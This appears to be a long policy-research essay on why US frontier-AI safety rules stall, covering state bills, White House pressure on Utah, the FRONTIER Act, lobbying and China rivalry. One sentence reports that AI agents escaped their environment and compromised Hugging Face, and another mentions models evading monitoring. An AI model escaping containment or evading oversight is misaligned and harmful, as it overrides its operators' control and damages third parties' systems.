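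Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, who will need one every year from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). None of the five leading American developers has its headquarters there. A state with few companies to lose adopted the audits that the state with the most to lose dropped, as we would expect if states compete to host companies.

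But Illinois acted after California, when developers already had to publish safety frameworks, so an audit added less work than it would have in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI also took part in the Illinois negotiations. The same companies would have to pay for the Illinois audits even if their offices stayed in San Francisco, and those audits may give California much of the same protection. Because this comparison covers only two states, which differ in many ways, it gives modest support to the subtler version of the claim.

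New York's RAISE Act fits the California pattern more closely. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Rebecca Kern, a policy journalist at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the legislation in both New York and Illinois. She therefore expects industry to put up less resistance to a federal law modeled on those acts. Company involvement may weaken a rule or make it workable, and an outsider would need to compare the drafts to tell which happened.

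### Nearly the same bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in Utah in January 2026. Much of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word. Both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Both give developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

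Fiefia's bill went further by requiring child protection plans for popular chatbots and allowing penalties of up to $3 million for repeat offenders. On January 27, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended it by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting.

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state senate, on February 12 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it considered "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) quoted the letter and noted that it gave no legal grounds. The law firm Mintz (2026) called it a "one-line memo". White House officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and a source told Axios that they had not suggested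 any change that would make it acceptable.

The bill never reached the Utah Senate, although several news reports say it died there. Two weeks after the letter, Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* that House leaders had held the bill on the floor. The bill's last entry on BillTrack50 (2026) is dated March 6, when the House filed it with the bills that had not passed. Fiefia says he withdrew it.

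The evidence for why HB 286 failed is better than for most rules that were never adopted. The date, sender and recipient of the White House letter are known, and the bill had been moving without opposition before it was sent. House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns. Melissa McKay, of a Utah child safety group that wanted the bill, told Axios that the letter had created enough confusion to doom it. It is reasonable to conclude that the White House stopped the bill, or at least that the bill would have had a much better chance without the letter.

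The evidence about why the White House did so is much weaker. Trump's official AI agenda has aimed at American "dominance" since his January 2025 order, so the phrase in the letter arguably reflects rivalry with China. But his agenda also reflects a dislike of regulation, which could also explain the phrase, and the letter did not explain how a published safety plan would help a foreign competitor.

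HB 286 could hardly have slowed American developers much, because any company it covered already had to prepare most of the same documents for California and could presumably have sent Utah similar ones. The letter makes more sense as an attempt to keep states from setting a national standard before Congress did. Axios observed that the California and Utah measures together might have set one. On this reading, the administration was protecting its control over AI policy, though China may still have been its reason for wanting that control.

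Utah's Republican leaders came closer to the race argument. They told Cabrera that they drew the line at regulating how companies develop AI, because developers might leave the country for laxer laws. Schultz also worried about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". That objection applies poorly to HB 286, which excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact anything that might endanger national security.

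The same legislature considered a second bill by Fiefia in the same session, which allows a comparison with HB 286. The second bill required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and banned sexual content and encouragement of self-harm in those conversations. While HB 286 sat on the floor, Schultz promised to move the companion chatbot bill forward, and the House passed it.

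Competition to host companies would lead to this result, since companies can escape rules on development more easily than rules on products. But White House policy would lead to it too. As Mintz noted, Trump had hinted in his December 2025 order on state AI laws that child safety rules might be exempt. Legislators thinking only about Washington's reaction would therefore have made the same choice between the two bills.

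Cost to the state is a poor explanation for the failure of Utah's H.B. 286. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated a net cost of $262,800, about a quarter of the maximum fine for a first violation.

### Calls to other Republican states

Utah was the first of several states where the White House intervened over AI bills. Bills in Nebraska and Tennessee originally resembled the laws in California and New York, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). After White House officials contacted the lawmakers involved, both bills were narrowed to cover only chatbots.

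The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, explained the change at a committee hearing on April 7. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said, adding that a phone call that morning had led to the cuts. He told his colleagues that the bill no longer regulated a company simply for being a frontier developer. Yager publicly stated the cause of the changes, which researchers usually have to infer from successive drafts, so the hearing is strong evidence of federal pressure. Because he did not give the White House's reason, it is only weak evidence of competitive pressure.

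In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that passed the state senate in March 2026, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to the floor. Perez told reporters that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). If he meant it, he blocked the bill because he agreed with the White House, not because he feared it. Axios also found that the prospect of angering the White House was discouraging other Republican lawmakers who wanted to pass AI safety bills.

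Party helps to explain which states gave way. A Republican president has more influence over Republican legislators, who may need his endorsement, than over Democratic legislators in California. Utah and California faced the same rivalry with China, so that rivalry can't by itself explain why their results differed, though it could explain why the White House intervened at all. The two states also differ in timing, because California enacted SB 53 before the December order.

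But fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March to complain about the pressure on Utah. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported. Primary voters had many other issues to consider, but his AI bill evidently didn't stop him from winning.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The administration wrote to individual states after Congress had refused to block AI laws in all of them. In 2025, a large budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

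The near-unanimous vote is good evidence that senators would not accept the race argument for a moratorium with no federal rules in its place. It does not show that all 99 senators wanted safety rules, because some wanted to protect their states' powers or particular laws on children and copyright, and senators often join the winning side once they can see which it is. The moratorium also had enough support to get into the bill.

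On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to do some of what Congress had rejected. It set up the task force to sue states, and Broadband Breakfast reports that it also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president cannot repeal a state law this way, but a state that wants the money has a reason to regulate AI less. This resembles regulatory chill, except that the pressure comes from the federal government instead of a company threatening to leave. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.

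Supporters of preemption give several kinds of reasons. CCIA's chief economist estimated that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. That argument doesn't depend on competition with other countries. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued partly on that ground when she warned that a patchwork of state laws could hurt both innovation and America's global competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

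Supporting a bill that would regulate frontier developers, Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin said America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Like Representative Guthrie, who wanted a kill switch but no pause, she cited rivalry with China to oppose one form of regulation while supporting another.

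### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Houchin supported the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4, 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo checks by licensed independent verifiers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

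Both parts of the trade, the auditing requirements and the limits on states, drew objections. NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" might expose trade secrets. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the limits on states, as did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, complained that the draft would turn the existing minimum standard in state laws into a maximum.

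The sponsors then split the 269-page draft into separate bills, partly because the whole might have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report serious incidents.
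- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also let an independent verifier assess them continuously.

The bill also gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Compared with the June draft, the July version exempts some developers from independent verification but brings in others that spend heavily on AI before they earn much, so it is not weaker in every respect.

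Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials could raise the coverage thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they could narrow the law's coverage without a vote in Congress but not widen it. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the definition doesn't specify which benefits count. If a verifier counted keeping ahead of China as a benefit, competitive pressure would become part of the safety standard.

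In return, the bill bars states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. This preemption would not amount to deregulation in California, because it would replace a law that doesn't require audits with one that does, although the state could no longer add its own duties in those areas.

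The White House's response to the bill could also help explain the letter to Utah. If it objected to HB 286 only because a state was making the rule, it should accept similar duties in a federal law. Rejecting them there too would mean that it objected to the duties themselves. In June, it was still unclear whether the administration supported the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even a clear refusal would not show whether the motive was rivalry with China or ordinary dislike of regulation.

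As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act has not reached the House floor. The bill tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, and that he called the process "frustratingly slow".

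Trahan instead published an outline of a revised bill on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her position has improved since Democrats won both houses of Congress. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on January 3, so somebody will almost certainly have to introduce the bill again. Keith reported that speakers from a state legislature, the industry and a privacy group at a Washington panel on December 1 all doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

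The bill's sponsors agree on audits and incident reports but disagree about state laws. They cite American leadership as an argument for the bill, so their disagreement looks like a bigger obstacle than competition with China.

### Rules under rivalry in China

China regulated generative AI before any American state did. Its interim measures took effect in August 2023, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT and had at least as much reason as American ones to fear delay. Competition with a country that is ahead in AI therefore does not prevent a government from imposing binding duties on its AI companies.

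China's duties on AI companies mostly address different harms than SB 53 does. SB 53 is about weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape control. In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public must keep it from producing content that threatens state power or conflicts with "core socialist values", and must take steps against discrimination and false information. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Chinese measures contain no equivalent of SB 53's catastrophic risk framework, so China is weak evidence about whether a country in a race will adopt that kind of rule.

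The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Utah's leaders drew a similar line between developing a model and selling a chatbot. The exemption fits the prediction that rivalry discourages rules on development more than rules on products. However, a government concerned mainly with what citizens read would regulate public services and ignore laboratories even without a foreign rival.

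The Chinese case weakens the claim that China won't accept any burden on its companies. But American legislators could still fear that China will skip tests for catastrophic risks while American companies have to run them.

### Bills that nobody wrote

All of these cases come from a selected sample, because somebody thought each rule worth drafting, found a sponsor and expected it to have some chance. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) reports that the number of AI bills in state legislatures rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to more than 1,200 in 2025. This growth shows that AI is not a forbidden topic in statehouses, but it does not show which proposals legislators decided not to make.

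The record of introduced bills could be misleading. Suppose legislators think of 100 rules and drop 60 because they expect the White House to object. They introduce the other 40, and the White House defeats 4. A researcher who looked only at the bills would conclude that the White House had blocked 10% of them, when it had kept 64 of the 100 rules from passing.

The bills in this section show some signs that legislators leave out rules they expect to fail. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener returned with SB 53, a much narrower bill based on the recommendations of the governor's expert group. Fiefia's bill then followed SB 53 and left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. Both men may have concluded that stricter rules could not pass. They may also have decided that disclosure was the better policy, and Fiefia told the House committee that he did not want to micromanage algorithms.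 We would need their drafts, or testimony from them or their staff, to know whether they gave up something they wanted.

Fiefia plans to reintroduce his proposal in 2027, this time as a state senator, and says Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits, which HB 286 did not contain. If his next bill is stricter than the one the White House rejected, fear of the White House's reaction is not deciding what he drafts. A bill without audits would be harder to interpret, because he has also said that lawmakers want to avoid expanding the government.

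## Lobbying records, hearings and the testimony of insiders

The text of a bill seldom shows what its author left out, or why. Lobbyists, senators and employees of frontier developers sometimes explain their positions in hearings, comments to federal agencies and petitions. They are usually trying to persuade someone, so their statements are better evidence of which arguments they expected to work than of their motives.

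### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the 15 hours of testimony for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. It identifies three themes: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests ("AI nationalism").

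The inevitability theme comes closest to describing a nondecision. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, told the second hearing that he didn't expect a pause in AI development, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Leach argues that such beliefs lead legislators to give up on slowing or shaping AI. That is plausible for a pause, since few people draft a bill they consider impossible, but the belief did not keep every strong rule out of the discussion. Blumenthal was holding hearings on how to regulate the industry, and at the first of them Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for licensing.

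The theme of AI nationalism includes arguments other than the race argument, so a count of the theme would overstate how often people made the race argument. Dally made the race argument when he asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's rules because they would harm the public, and added that something needed to be done. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses, and did not mention a foreign rival in the passage Leach quotes.

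Leach does not report how often each theme came up. Leach also searched for ideas that industry had shaped, so Polsby's complaint about observers who find what they are looking for may apply. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eleven of them have an industry label, and three of those eleven also have another label. About half of the witnesses therefore came from industry, which is a large share but not the overwhelming majority that Leach describes.

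Leach also finds the testimony contradictory because industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also so fragile that rules might stall it. Both claims can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to stall in one country, as the race argument assumes.

### Comments to federal agencies

Federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before making a rule, and they also ask for comments when they only want information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the responses to 40 such requests that ten agencies made about AI. After removing mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

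Companies cited less than every group except private individuals, which suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with technical information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from companies, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

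Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence the companies supply. Their data can't test this, because they recorded what each comment cited but not its position. They also didn't look for the race argument. The same comments would be a good place to look for it, because a researcher could check whether a company warns about China in every docket or only in those on frontier models.

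The corpus is less useful for studying rules that were never adopted, because Tran and colleagues kept only requests that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. If an agency read the comments and quietly dropped the idea, the request would not be among the 40.

### What OpenAI and Google asked for

In early 2025, the White House asked the public for suggestions for an AI Action Plan that would support American dominance in AI without excessive regulation. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. The request's framing gave respondents a reason to mention foreign competitors, whatever they privately thought about them.

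OpenAI (2025) proposed a "voluntary partnership" in which companies would share information with the federal government and get relief from state laws. It asked for "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security" and gave California's SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier. OpenAI also argued that China benefits from the burdens states impose, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

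OpenAI also used the rivalry with China to support all its other requests: freedom to train on copyrighted material, new infrastructure, faster government adoption of AI, and export rules that would help American companies sell abroad. An argument that a company uses for every request is weak evidence of why it opposes any particular rule.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked the federal government to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws on frontier AI. Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do to innovation and national competitiveness. It mentioned global competition but not China when arguing for preemption.

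Abiri treats such submissions as part of a wider campaign in which companies and politicians use national security to make regulation look unpatriotic. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri also cites a technology trade group that told a 2023 Senate hearing that excessive regulation would give authoritarian nations an advantage.

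But people who wanted rules talked about China too. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned when he launched his framework for AI legislation in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and "set the rules of the game". President Biden used his farewell address to call for safeguards and to insist that America, not China, must lead. Abiri quotes both men, and his examples show that concern about China was widespread among people who disagreed about regulation. Counting speeches that mention China would therefore not distinguish supporters of rules, such as Schumer, from opponents, such as Cruz.

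### When losing the lead is the danger

Many people who make the race argument believe they are defending safety. They think a less careful or more hostile developer would take the lead if America slowed down, and that this would be worse than the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that a pause in America would only hand power to adversaries.

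Critics of racing accept part of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists being overtaken by a rival as one of its dangers, along with war and the loss of human control. Some analysts it cites fear that very advanced AI could nullify a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines or by making a missile defense that stops every missile. In its submission, OpenAI raised the more immediate worry that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

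A developer that is well ahead can spend months on extra tests and still be first, so a rule that eliminates that lead might leave no developer with time to be careful.

Some invented numbers show when this argument defeats a rule. Suppose China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 10% if an American company does. The overall risk is

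0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

Suppose a safety rule cuts the American risk to 6% but slows American companies. The rule lowers the overall risk only if China's chance of being first stays below one-third. If that chance rises to 25%, the overall risk falls to 12%, but if it rises to 40%, the overall risk climbs to 15.6%.

The argument is coherent, but its force depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety plan would hardly change China's chances, whereas a long ban on training might. The argument also assumes that the lead will last, which Abiri disputes, and that the rival is more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Who builds such a system also matters less if the main danger is that nobody can control it. If an unregulated developer in either country posed a 10% risk, the rule in this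 example would reduce the overall risk however much it helped China build superintelligence first.

### Cause, reason or pretext

Suppose a company writes to a senator that a bill would help China. The company may oppose the bill because it fears China, in which case it would accept the bill if China had no AI industry. It may sincerely fear China but be ready to oppose the bill over its cost anyway. Or it may not believe what it wrote. The letter would look the same in each case, so more letters like it can't show which explanation is right.

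A pretext can still block a rule if a senator believes it, so researchers have to study the person who made the argument separately from the person who acted on it.

One easy test is to look at how a company argues when no foreign rival is involved. In its submission, Google also asked for a national approach to privacy, on the grounds that differing state laws create "compliance uncertainties" and can slow innovation. Google wanted much the same remedy as for frontier AI, but didn't give foreign competition as a reason. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that Altman warned OpenAI might leave the EU if its regulations became too onerous. His complaint was about the burden of compliance, and would make sense even if China had no AI companies. Both examples suggest that this burden alone can make these companies resist rules, though their fear of China may still be genuine.

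The China argument was used against regulation before frontier AI existed. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which Abiri quotes, Mark Zuckerberg called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The hearing was about privacy, and a breakup would have limited the size of a social network, so the argument can evidently be used against quite different rules. Zuckerberg may have believed it, but he wrote the notes for a public hearing, so they don't show what he thought in private.

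Another test is whether a company will accept losses to stay ahead of China. Export controls on AI chips are meant to slow China, but they also reduce some American companies' sales. Google supported the security goals of the controls but objected that they put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the ban on exports to China but remove limits on how much computing power other countries could buy. Neither response proves insincerity, because controls can be badly designed, but a company that feared China above all would presumably accept more inconvenience.

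A company's requests can also change while its rivals stay the same. OpenAI's have changed several times.

| Date | What OpenAI proposed | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Inspections and audits above a capability threshold, perhaps with a cap on yearly progress | An international authority |
| March 2025 | Voluntary partnership and protection from state laws | Nobody |
| June 2026 | A body that could coordinate a slowdown | An international organization |
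| November 2026 | Common limits on capability | Left open |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) and the third from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Fortune (2025) noted the first change at the time, writing that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago".

Rivalry with China might explain the change in 2025, since DeepSeek had just released a model that OpenAI considered on par with several American ones. But a new president who disliked AI regulation had also just taken office and asked for advice on achieving dominance. Rivalry alone does less to explain why OpenAI asked for limits again in 2026, when nothing suggested that China had stopped competing.

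Anthropic faced the same Chinese competitors and the same president. Abiri reports that its own submission in March 2025 endorsed strengthening "America's dominance". Yet in June 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that companies were disclosing their safety practices voluntarily but might lose the incentive to do so as their models grew more powerful. The two companies wanted different things from the government despite similar pressure and similar language about American leadership, so a researcher can't infer a company's position on a rule from how often it mentions the race.

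### What money can show

Organizations that lobby Congress must regularly report roughly how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted, but not which side they took or what they argued. Lobbying disclosures are therefore weaker evidence than the sums of money in them make them seem. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, but their entries in a register of this kind could look the same.

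A rise in total spending is just as ambiguous. Companies lobby more when more bills threaten them, so spending may go up because legislators have started to take regulation seriously.

Campaign spending shows which candidates a group prefers. It is harder to tell whether the money changed who won, because donors often back people who were likely to win anyway. An industry group that loses most of its races may still influence policy by convincing sitting legislators that supporting an AI bill could lose them their seats. Those legislators might then never introduce such bills, and there might be no record of why. Even where money clearly decided a race, the amount spent would not show whether the donors feared China, a domestic competitor or the cost of an audit.

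The result of the November 2026 midterms may be better evidence than the spending on them. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, while the rivalry with China will probably be much the same as it was in December. If Congress then quickly passes duties like those in the FRONTIER Act, Republican control of Congress was probably a bigger obstacle than the rivalry. The comparison will be imperfect because recent AI security incidents have also made the danger more vivid, and Trump can still veto a bill.

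### Insiders who want a common limit

At its sixth hearing, the Senate subcommittee heard from insiders including Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI. Leach's thematic analysis quotes neither, so it is weak evidence of what former employees think of the race argument.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from when it had 1,134 signatures, of which 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

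The insiders who signed the petition know how competition affects their employers, but they are less able to explain what happens in Congress. In Ontario, even a minister might not have known what government lawyers knew about vetted proposals, and an AI engineer is further from the process than a minister or a government lawyer. The petition is therefore good evidence that many insiders want government help with slowing down, but weak evidence about why the government hasn't provided it.

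Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, writing that no lab understood how to align and monitor its systems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He also wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown, but the plan needs*.

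*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. They said the pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind its competitors.

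This is close to what the race models predict, since developers in the SAFE/UNSAFE game should want a binding limit once the risk is high enough. OpenAI's requests in 2025 and 2026 fit that pattern if its estimate of the danger rose between them. The company had reason to raise its estimate, because in August its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

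OpenAI paused alone, although Axios had summed up the developers' view in July as a belief that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays fit less well with the idea that competitive pressure blocks safety measures, but both were short, so they don't show that either company could risk a long one.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The models predict support for a limit that rivals cannot evade. Without enforcement, a common limit is only a shared commitment, like the September accord with the White House. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* reports that Trump called that accord "morally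 binding".

Amodei published his outline a few hours before OpenAI's. He asked for a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models, and states could add stricter rules. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, in Diario TI, reports that he wants the law alongside export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centers. This combination fits the theoretical models better because it would bind every American developer and also slow Chinese rivals, which an American law cannot reach.

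Companies can want a common limit for reasons other than fear of losing ground. A limit might protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect, and International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called an informal understanding among the heads of four labs in September a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats agreements between labs as a possible antitrust problem, and a company worried about that might prefer a law to a private deal.

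Anthropic replied to OpenAI on December 4, disagreeing about which measure the limits should use. OpenAI wants to base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures as pretraining loss, which is perplexity on a logarithmic scale, so a lower number means better prediction.

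| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. He would rather combine capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, independent auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

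Kaplan's objection looks technically sound, and Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. But the exchange suggests that rivalry could delay a rule every company claims to want, because each would benefit most from a measure on which its competitors reach the limit first. The race models leave out any bargaining over how to measure progress. Nothing in the exchange shows that Anthropic was bargaining in this way, and Kaplan published the loss figures for Anthropic's own models, which gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

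He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Most of the frontier AI bills use that number as the threshold, so such a law could miss models that legislators meant to cover.

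## A test case: government approval before an advanced model is released

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. AI developers need no such approval to release a model, although politicians and developers have repeatedly proposed requiring it since 2023. The proposal was popular in the Senate that year, had lost its best-known supporter by 2025, and returned in 2026 in talks that included senior Republicans. American and Chinese developers competed throughout this period, so any explanation based on competitive pressure has to cover both the decline in support and the proposal's return.

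### Choosing the rule

A researcher who picks a rule because its failure looks suspicious has partly decided the answer in advance. A fairer method is to start from a list that other people made before anyone knew which items would fail.

One such list comes from the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of May 16, 2023. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would adopt if they were "queen or king for a day". Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published the answers:

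- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an agency to license the most capable AI projects, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits.
- Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before wide release, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research.
- Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted companies to disclose their training data and how their models perform, limits on the riskiest uses, and impact assessments.

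By the end of 2026, California required some disclosure and Illinois had passed a law on audits, but no American law required approval before release. Competitive pressure could explain this, since approval can delay a release more than disclosure or audits can. But approval is also the most demanding for officials, who would have to judge whether a model is safe, so it might have lagged behind even without a foreign rival.

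The researcher also has to define "approval" before reading the bills. In this section, a rule counts as approval if it would let the government keep a frontier model off the market because the model is dangerous. A rule that requires developers to submit a model for testing does not count if they can release it whatever the result.

### 2023 and 2024: licensing

In his opening statement in May 2023, Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. Senator Mazie Hirono couldn't imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for AI. Altman told her he meant future systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to arrive, rather than the models of 2023.

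Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could revoke a developer's license. In the same exchange, he said that the United States would "never quite get this right" without doing something about China. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as other supporters of a federal AI agency. Montgomery opposed a new agency, though she thought some AI tools might need a license.

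That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as reproduced in AGORA, would require companies developing models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework doesn't make clear whether the body could refuse a particular model after seeing its test results, so it may or may not meet the definition. It also calls for controls on exporting advanced AI to China, so Blumenthal and Hawley evidently saw licensing at home as compatible with competing abroad.

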